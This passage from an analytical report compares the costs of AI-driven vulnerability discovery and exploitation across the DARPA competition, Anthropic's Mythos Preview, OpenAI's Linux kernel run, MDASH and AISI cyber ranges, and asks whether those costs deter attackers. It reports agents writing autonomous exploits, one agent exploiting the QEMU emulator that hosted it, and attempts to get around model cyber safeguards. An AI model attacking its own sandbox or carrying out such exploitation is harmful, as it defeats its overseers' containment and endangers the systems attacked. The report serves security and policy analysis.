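2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet would get a 5.
3. Separate copies of Claude Code worked on different files, highest ratings first. Their instructions were a single paragraph that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. Each agent read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and wrote a report if it found something.
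4. Another agent read the reports and dropped bugs that were real but unimportant.

This scaffolding had no fuzzing engines, no notation for input formats and no list of sinks. It kept the sanitizer, and the researchers had seen no false positives in FFmpeg when they wrote.

Years of fuzzing had failed to find one of the FFmpeg flaws. A video frame consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number. But a frame with 65,536 slices has a slice numbered 65,535, and FFmpeg then treats an empty entry as a neighbouring block and writes outside its memory. As with the encoded path in Commons Compress, random changes would almost never produce the right input, but someone reading the code who notices the two meanings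 of 65,535 can construct the frame directly. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit, so they did not consider it critical.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and turned up several other flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They produced several dozen findings as well as a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. If "several dozen" means at least 36, the average cost per finding was about $560 or less. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

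The same scaffolding also produced exploits. In FreeBSD, another operating system, a file-sharing server copied up to 400 bytes of a message into a space with room for 96. This is the same mistake as in the photo-caption example. In the competition, a message long enough to crash the server would have been a complete PoV. Mythos Preview went further, getting past the server's check on incoming requests and adding an attacker's key to the list of keys the machine trusts. The attack was too long for one request, so the model split it across six. It had no human help after the initial prompt. Another company had shown that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

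The competition's record doesn't include the cost of turning a crash into an exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that doing this for an already public flaw in the Linux kernel took half a day and under $1,000 in model fees. Several thousand scans of the kernel produced no exploit that worked over a network, but the model did write nearly a dozen that combined two to four flaws to take over a machine from an ordinary account.

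People still chose the targets and prepared the containers. Anthropic hired security contractors to check every report by hand before a maintainer saw it. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reviews. Checking and repair were much slower than the search, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities by the time of the announcement.

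By contrast, users needed little expertise to find the flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take control of a program remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning. They presumably had access to colleagues' tools, so a novice elsewhere might have needed longer.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In October 2026 OpenAI used a chain of agents to search the Linux kernel, where nearly every system in the 2024 semifinal had failed. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published the next month, reports 948 flaws that allow local privilege escalation, with a draft patch for each, at a cost of $1.2 million in model fees. Such flaws let an attacker who already has an ordinary account on a machine gain root access, or full control.

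Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes a system in which groups of agents worked in sequence. Scout agents chose the code most worth searching, and analyst agents read it for faulty logic. Triage agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can crash safely. Exploit agents tried to gain root access against the kernel's usual defences, and the system drafted patches for people to review. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report, the scouts narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7 per cent of the kernel's code.

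Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the count at each stage. The search produced 2,308 candidates, and the agents reproduced 1,724 of them. They wrote 1,169 working exploits, which came to 948 distinct flaws once OpenAI had compared the variants and the fixes they needed. As in the competition, the unit cost depends on where one stops counting:

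| Result | Number | Total model fees divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaw | 2,308 | $520 |
| Reproduced flaw | 1,724 | $700 |
| Distinct flaw with a working root exploit | 948 | $1,279 |
| Root exploit that also worked in a hardened setup | 21 | $58,000 |

The last row comes from OpenNET's account of a test in the environment of kernelCTF, a Google contest that exposes much less of the kernel to attackers. If OpenAI tried all 948 exploits there, only about 2 per cent succeeded. Still, that one run produced nearly as many successful exploits as the 26 that contestants had managed in all of 2026.

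OpenNET also compares the $1,279 with prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable exploit at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, and concludes that the run was 16 to 55 times cheaper. This comparison has the same weakness as DARPA's comparison with bug bounties. The result also depends on how well the target is defended, since an exploit for the hardened setup would cost $58,000, which is within the range of those prizes.

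OpenAI had tried something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Radar Digital reports 166 exploitable flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per flaw fell by nearly 60 per cent in three months, even though developers had been fixing the kernel in the meantime. Sources disagree about which model OpenAI used in October. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names GPT-6 Cyber. The newer name is more consistent with *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026), which describes an unreleased model.

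The $1.2 million excludes wages, although OpenNET reports that a person checked every exploit and every patch. At the $125 an hour used earlier, spending four hours checking each of the 948 flaws would cost $474,000, adding about 40 per cent to the total. A full day on each would cost $948,000. Engineers probably also had to redo some patches. If about a fifth were wrong, as with the best coding agents in Team Atlanta's study, that would be about 190 patches.

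The model fees also exclude the work of building the pipeline. According to OpenNET, one hazard of that work appeared during the run. An agent's attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept crashing. The agent traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, the program that simulated the computer, and added that flaw to its report. At the next stage, another agent wrote an exploit for QEMU. Anyone who runs agents this capable has to isolate them from the rest of the network more carefully than the finalists had to isolate a fuzzer.

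OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a separate sprint in which more than 250 people worked to secure the company's own systems. At the rate assumed earlier for an experienced engineer, one week of their time would cost about $1.15 million, nearly as much as the models cost in the kernel run.

After ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the flaws had been fixed in the kernel, 43 patches were in preparation and 299 flaws were under public discussion. Some of that progress came from kernel developers who had found the same problems independently. OpenAI sent the most serious reports first and is handling the rest with partners in a programme it launched in June. Trail of Bits, a finalist in the DARPA challenge, helped build the programme, and its security engineers review AI findings before passing them on, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026).

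### How MDASH's findings shrank to 99 reports

Microsoft's MDASH is a "multi-agent harness", meaning software that coordinates several agents, not a fuzzing harness. By May 2026 it had found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Gartner's *Microsoft MDASH Shifts Security Remediation Focus From LLMs to AI Agent Harness* (2026). Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub then tried it on six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports, which went to the projects privately.

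Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, at most one raw finding in twenty became a report. OpenAI's agents reproduced three quarters of their 2,308 candidates, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because those candidates had already passed through the analyst agents. Raw findings are whatever a system produces before filtering, and may include duplicates, false alarms and trivial bugs, so a cost per raw finding would mean very little.

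Having an engineer filter 2,000 findings by hand, at fifteen minutes each, would cost $62,500, or about $630 for each of the 99 reports that survived. Without a filter, the sorting would fall to the maintainers of the six projects, many of them probably volunteers. Even the 99 reports average more than 16 per project. At four hours per report, one project's share would take a single maintainer more than a week and a half.

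### Setting the 2025 and 2026 costs side by side

None of the costs in this table includes labour, and a dash marks a gap.

| Search | One result | Cost per result | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition final, every team but Lacrosse | A flaw, usually planted, proved by a crash | $940 to $2,690 | Computing and models |
| Competition final, all teams together | A real flaw proved by a crash | $14,400 | Computing and models, including the search for planted flaws |
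| Atlantis modules on OSS-CRS | A bug reported in real software | About $50 | Computing and models |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | A finding of any severity | $560 or less | The whole search, without staff |
| Mythos Preview on a known Linux flaw | A working exploit | Under $1,000 | Models, but not finding the flaw |
| OpenAI on the Linux kernel | A real flaw with a working exploit and a draft patch | $1,279 | Models |
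| MDASH pilot | A checked report to a real project | – | – |

OpenAI spent roughly as much to find a real flaw, produce an exploit and propose a repair as a finalist spent to crash a program through a planted flaw (first row). The competition's run costs are therefore an outdated estimate of what the best-equipped searchers pay.

The size of the price drop is harder to determine. OpenAI's $700 per reproduced flaw is about a twentieth of the $14,400 per real flaw in the final, but it excludes computing for fuzzers, on which the finalists spent most of their money. Counting only model fees, the finalists spent about $3,200 per real flaw, or roughly five times OpenAI's figure. Part of that remaining difference may reflect the target. The kernel has some 40 million lines of code and evidently contained many flaws, whereas a smaller, well-fuzzed library may contain few.

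The dollar figures also measure different things. The finalists spent an allowance from the organisers. OpenAI's figure is what a customer would pay at OpenAI's prices, though customers could not yet use the model. The company's actual cost may be higher or lower.

The total bill can be very large even when the unit cost is low. The kernel run cost more than three times as much as all seven finalists together spent in the scored round. A $20,000 search might not yield 16 exploits. It could find fewer if it missed the best places to look, or more if it found the easiest flaws first.

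### Stronger models or better scaffolding

The finalists defend their own systems on quality as well as price. Brunson told Cybersecurity Dive that companies using Claude might pay for "very low-information bugs". Nighswander called Mythos Preview "very cool" but said that his field had been using AI to find vulnerabilities for a while. His company, Theori, has some evidence for this. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* reports that Theori's product, Xint Code, used a language model to scan the Linux kernel for about an hour, which led to an exploit that gives root access on many versions of Linux. The scan must have cost far less than $1.2 million, though that hour doesn't include the work of developing the exploit.

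Anthropic reported costs of about $10,000 for FFmpeg and under $20,000 for OpenBSD, so Brunson's warning of bills of $50,000 or more looks high for a single project. Those costs are still hundreds of times the $50 limit on model fees for each of the eight projects that Atlantis's modules searched through OSS-CRS. The cheaper search may be better value for ordinary bugs in neglected software. It is much less clear that it would have found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and nobody seems to have run both searches on the same code.

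Gartner goes further than the finalists and calls the multi-agent harness, rather than the model alone, the "definitive key" to finding vulnerabilities, but sixteen discoveries by one product cannot establish that. A fair test would give the same models a plain prompt and the same budget, then count the vulnerabilities they missed.

The opposing view is that a strong enough model makes most hand-built structure unnecessary. Anthropic's four-step scaffolding supports this view, as do two tests in which Carlini and colleagues repeated a task with different models. In one, each model tried each of roughly 7,000 entry points once, across about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. The researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next.

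| Model | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | A few | A few | 10 |

In the other test, the models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The stronger model's gain in exploits was far larger than its gain in simple crashes, which roughly doubled. A competition that scored only crashes and patches would not have measured the gain in exploits.

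Anthropic was testing its own product, and its scaffolding may happen to suit the newer model. But the company says that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these skills and that they came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, further general improvements could keep raising performance without any new security engineering. OpenAI's July and October runs also suggest that better models raise performance, but they are weaker evidence because the later run cost 2.4 times as much and the company may have improved the pipeline as well as the model.

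There is less evidence from tests that keep the model fixed and vary the scaffolding. Team Atlanta compared agent frameworks and found that the choice mattered little, but the comparison covered only repair. There seems to be no equivalent comparison for finding flaws in real software.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A stronger model can find and exploit flaws that a weaker one misses, while good scaffolding mostly reduces wasted spending. OpenAI had one of the strongest models available and still used scouts to set aside 93 per cent of the kernel. If the cost of analysis is proportional to the amount of code, analysing the whole kernel would have made that stage about 14 times as expensive. Anthropic's file ratings serve the same purpose. In both cases the model chose where to look, whereas several finalists had written search patterns and lists of dangerous instructions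 to do this.

The work a newcomer would have to do to build a system has therefore changed more than the price of a run. A capable engineer could probably reproduce Anthropic's four steps within a month for about $20,000, compared with the base estimate of $840,000 in labour for the smallest finalist team. The engineer would still have to get each project to build, provide isolated machines and confirm that the findings were real, tasks that caused much of the trouble in the 2025 final. A user who wants maintainers to accept the results also has to pay people to review them.

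## Whether the costs hold back attackers

Almost everyone who built or paid for the systems described so far was working for defenders. Their costs would hold back attackers too if the following argument is sound:

1. Dangerous automation of the search for vulnerabilities requires a pipeline, a series of programs and models that pass work to one another, and only scarce experts can design one.
2. The pipeline is expensive to build and run.
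3. It breaks down outside the conditions its builders prepared it for.
4. Therefore, few people can have one.

The argument matters for AI risk because it concerns systems that are dangerous without being generally capable. The finalists' systems could not plan and carry out an attack by themselves, which is the ability behind much of the worry about AI and hacking. BugBuster, for example, proved 41 flaws with only $1,100 of model fees, because fuzzers and hand-written code did most of the searching. A safety test of the model alone would have missed most of what BugBuster could do. But a system that depends so heavily on human design can spread only as fast as people can design or copy it, and that limit disappears if models learn to do the designers' work.

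### Whether it takes scarce experts

The competition's record supports this premise for 2025. Many of the finalists had built such systems before but still needed one to two years, and most of their systems broke down in the final. About 35 other teams didn't reach the final.

The main counterexample is FuzzingBrain, which placed fourth with a team of about eight. Its result shows that a few experts can build a competitive system, but because its builders were university researchers in the field, it doesn't show that amateurs could.

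Many attackers could assemble a small team of experts. A government that already employs vulnerability researchers could assign eight of them to such a project for a year. For these attackers, automation would mainly increase output. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

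The need for expert designers could still hold back individuals and small criminal groups, but they can now download the finalists' code. Setting up that code still takes a capable person, but it is much less work than designing a system. Stronger models further reduce the need for experts. Anthropic engineers without security training used one to get a working exploit overnight.

### What an attacker can leave out and what he must add

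A defender's budget is a poor estimate of an attacker's because the two have different jobs.

| Part of the work | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wants to find every serious flaw | May need only one |
| Repair | Needs a patch that keeps the software working | Needs none |
| False alarms | Waste other people's time and cost him their trust | Waste only his own time |
| Proof | Can stop at a crash | Usually needs a working exploit |
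| Access to the target | Has the code and can test it freely | May have neither the source code nor a copy to test |
| Secrecy | Can work openly | Has to avoid being noticed |

The difference in coverage has a large effect. Suppose a program contains five flaws and a system has the same independent chance, *p*, of finding each one. It finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ and all five with probability *p*⁵. For *p*, the table uses the shares of planted flaws that two systems found in the final.

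| System | Chance per flaw | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 59% | 99% | 7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 35% | 88% | 0.5% |

An attacker would therefore lose little by using the weaker system, even though the team that built it was about a sixth the size. Real flaws aren't independent, because the ones a system misses often have features in common. That lowers the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw and raises the defender's chance of finding all five.

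The need for an exploit, by contrast, makes an attacker's job harder. If only one flaw in ten can be turned into a useful exploit, FuzzingBrain's chance of finding a usable flaw in the program drops from 88 to 16 per cent. An attacker can bring the chance back up to 83 per cent by searching ten programs, but only if it doesn't matter which one he breaks.

The share of flaws that attackers can use varies widely. Very few of the crashes that Mythos Preview caused in OSS-Fuzz projects gave it complete control of a program. OpenAI's agents wrote working exploits for more than half of the Linux kernel flaws they had reproduced, but they had been looking for flaws of a kind useful to attackers.

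If one flaw in ten is usable, the finalists' $14,400 per real flaw becomes about $144,000 per usable flaw, not including the cost of writing an exploit. That is an overestimate, but even $48,000 would deter most amateurs, though not a state. By October 2026, OpenAI's model fees for a kernel flaw with a working exploit were less than 1% of the $144,000 estimate.

An attacker can also save on development by leaving out the patching component or downloading a finished system. Cost therefore held back small groups that had to build everything themselves in 2025, but it was never much of an obstacle for wealthy ones.

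### Whether the systems work on unfamiliar software

The breakdowns in the final support this premise, but the ban on human help made them worse, and an attacker can restart a stalled program. FuzzingBrain later found vulnerabilities in real projects, which suggests that a finalist's system can work well outside the competition when its builders maintain it.

An attacker looking for flaws in widely used open-source software can also skip any project his tools handle poorly. Someone trying to break into a particular company has less choice. The company may run commercial software whose source code the attacker can't get, and the finalists' systems need source code.

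Limited computing power is another obstacle for a lone attacker. Zhang and colleagues point out that individual developers and small teams need a cheap system that runs on one machine. They are writing about adoption by defenders, but a criminal with one computer has the same problem. The laptop version of Buttercup partly solves it for both defenders and attackers.

Many attackers don't need a new vulnerability, so the cost of finding one doesn't hold them back. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

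### Breaking into a simulated company for $168

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models carry out whole attacks on simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least some networks of that kind by itself once it had access to them.

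At that point, one could still argue that people were cheaper. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, noted that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in only 3 of 10 attempts, and estimated the cost at $2,900 to $3,500 per success. A human expert would need 14 hours, costing $1,750 to about $2,600 at $125 to $190 an hour. Bowley's estimate implies around $1,000 per run, which may be too high. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, though Mythos Preview may have cost more.

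The comparison soon changed. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median times and costs:

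| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

At Bowley's rates, $168 would pay for about an hour of a human expert's time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools as they worked. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. In the competition, people had built the tools in advance.

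AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make the public versions refuse such work. The network had automated defences but no staff watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had no login credentials, but AISI describes their position as assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

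The $168 therefore covers the model's work from a favourable starting point inside the network, but not the cost of getting that foothold or staying hidden. At the median speed, a security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice something was wrong.

Even so, model fees are unlikely to stop an attacker. If each attempt cost $168 and security staff blocked 99 of every 100, the fees would be only $16,800 per success. The 99 failures would be a more serious problem for the attacker than the fees, since each attempt could expose him or make him lose his foothold.

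GPT-6 Astra won every completed run on Zero Energy, but it still fails against some real targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, whose tests include real software and hardware, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level, Elite.

### Access to the strongest models

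The main obstacle for an attacker who wants to use GPT-6.2 Astra in this way is getting it without its safeguards. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whose activity it monitors. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent is not an attacker's chance of success, because a network attack takes many requests, and OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and restricts accounts it considers risky.

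These controls work only while the model stays on its supplier's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where no supplier can refuse a request or close an account. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap has since narrowed, and The Decoder puts it at about seven months on The Last Ones. Open models can also be much cheaper. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but an attacker would pay more per success if some runs failed.

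If a seven-month gap also applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. This is a guess, and AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

The argument's conclusion that few people can have such a capability may therefore still be true of the strongest systems at the end of 2026, but mainly because companies restrict access to the models. The difficulty of building a pipeline, which the argument relies on, matters much less. The restrictions may protect defenders for only a matter of months.

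### The dispute over publishing the systems

DARPA required the finalists to publish their code because it expected defenders to gain most. The agency's director, Stephen Winchell, said at the results announcement that the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". He argued, as DARPA reported, that existing methods are slow and expensive and depend on a limited workforce, while adversaries already use AI. The finalists say that cheap, open tools can also reach small software projects and infrastructure operators that could never afford a commercial service.

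Winchell assumes that a shortage of experts holds defenders back and that publishing the code eases that shortage. But if the code can do the work of scarce experts for a hospital, it can also do that work for a criminal. Supporters of publication therefore need a reason to expect it to help defenders more than attackers.

One possible reason is that defenders often have better access to their own software. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools could help attackers "if they get access to the same data". A company can run the tools on its private source code. Attackers have the same code as defenders when the software is open source, which is the kind the competition was designed to protect.

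Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defensive work often has no clear measure of success. It also takes place on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

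Chismon was writing about defence in general, but the competition's results fit his argument. Attackers and defenders can both easily tell whether a PoV works, because the program either crashes or doesn't. Patches are harder to judge, and even the leading systems submitted wrong ones that had passed the systems' own checks. Attackers also don't need permission to use such a system, whereas some infrastructure operators couldn't get permission to use Theori's.

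DARPA could have limited the code to approved users, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That would have kept the code from some attackers, at least until somebody leaked it, but it would also have excluded maintainers who had no time to apply and researchers who wanted to take the systems apart. It is too late to add such limits, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

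On the public evidence, publishing the teams' code in 2025 has probably helped defenders more than attackers so far. Maintainers have fixed many of the flaws that the finalists reported. The code probably helped attackers little, because most of the systems were hard for outsiders to run and general models soon caught up with them. That judgement would not justify publishing a system that could reliably turn flaws into exploits, because attackers need that step and the competition left it out.

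### Evidence of misuse

Cybersecurity Dive's account of what became of the finalists' systems mentions no use of them by criminals or states. Martin reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that as of late September 2026 nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

Neither article was an investigation into misuse of the released code, so they are only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Martin's observation covers just a few months, and Chismon still expects AI-enabled attacks to grow. A state that found a valuable flaw might also keep it for years and use it rarely, which would hardly affect the number of attacks.

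Misuse of these systems would be hard to recognise. Anyone can download the code without registering, and an attacker could take only one component. Investigators who reconstruct a break-in may identify the flaw that let the attacker in, but the flaw looks the same whether Atlantis, an ordinary fuzzer or a person found it.
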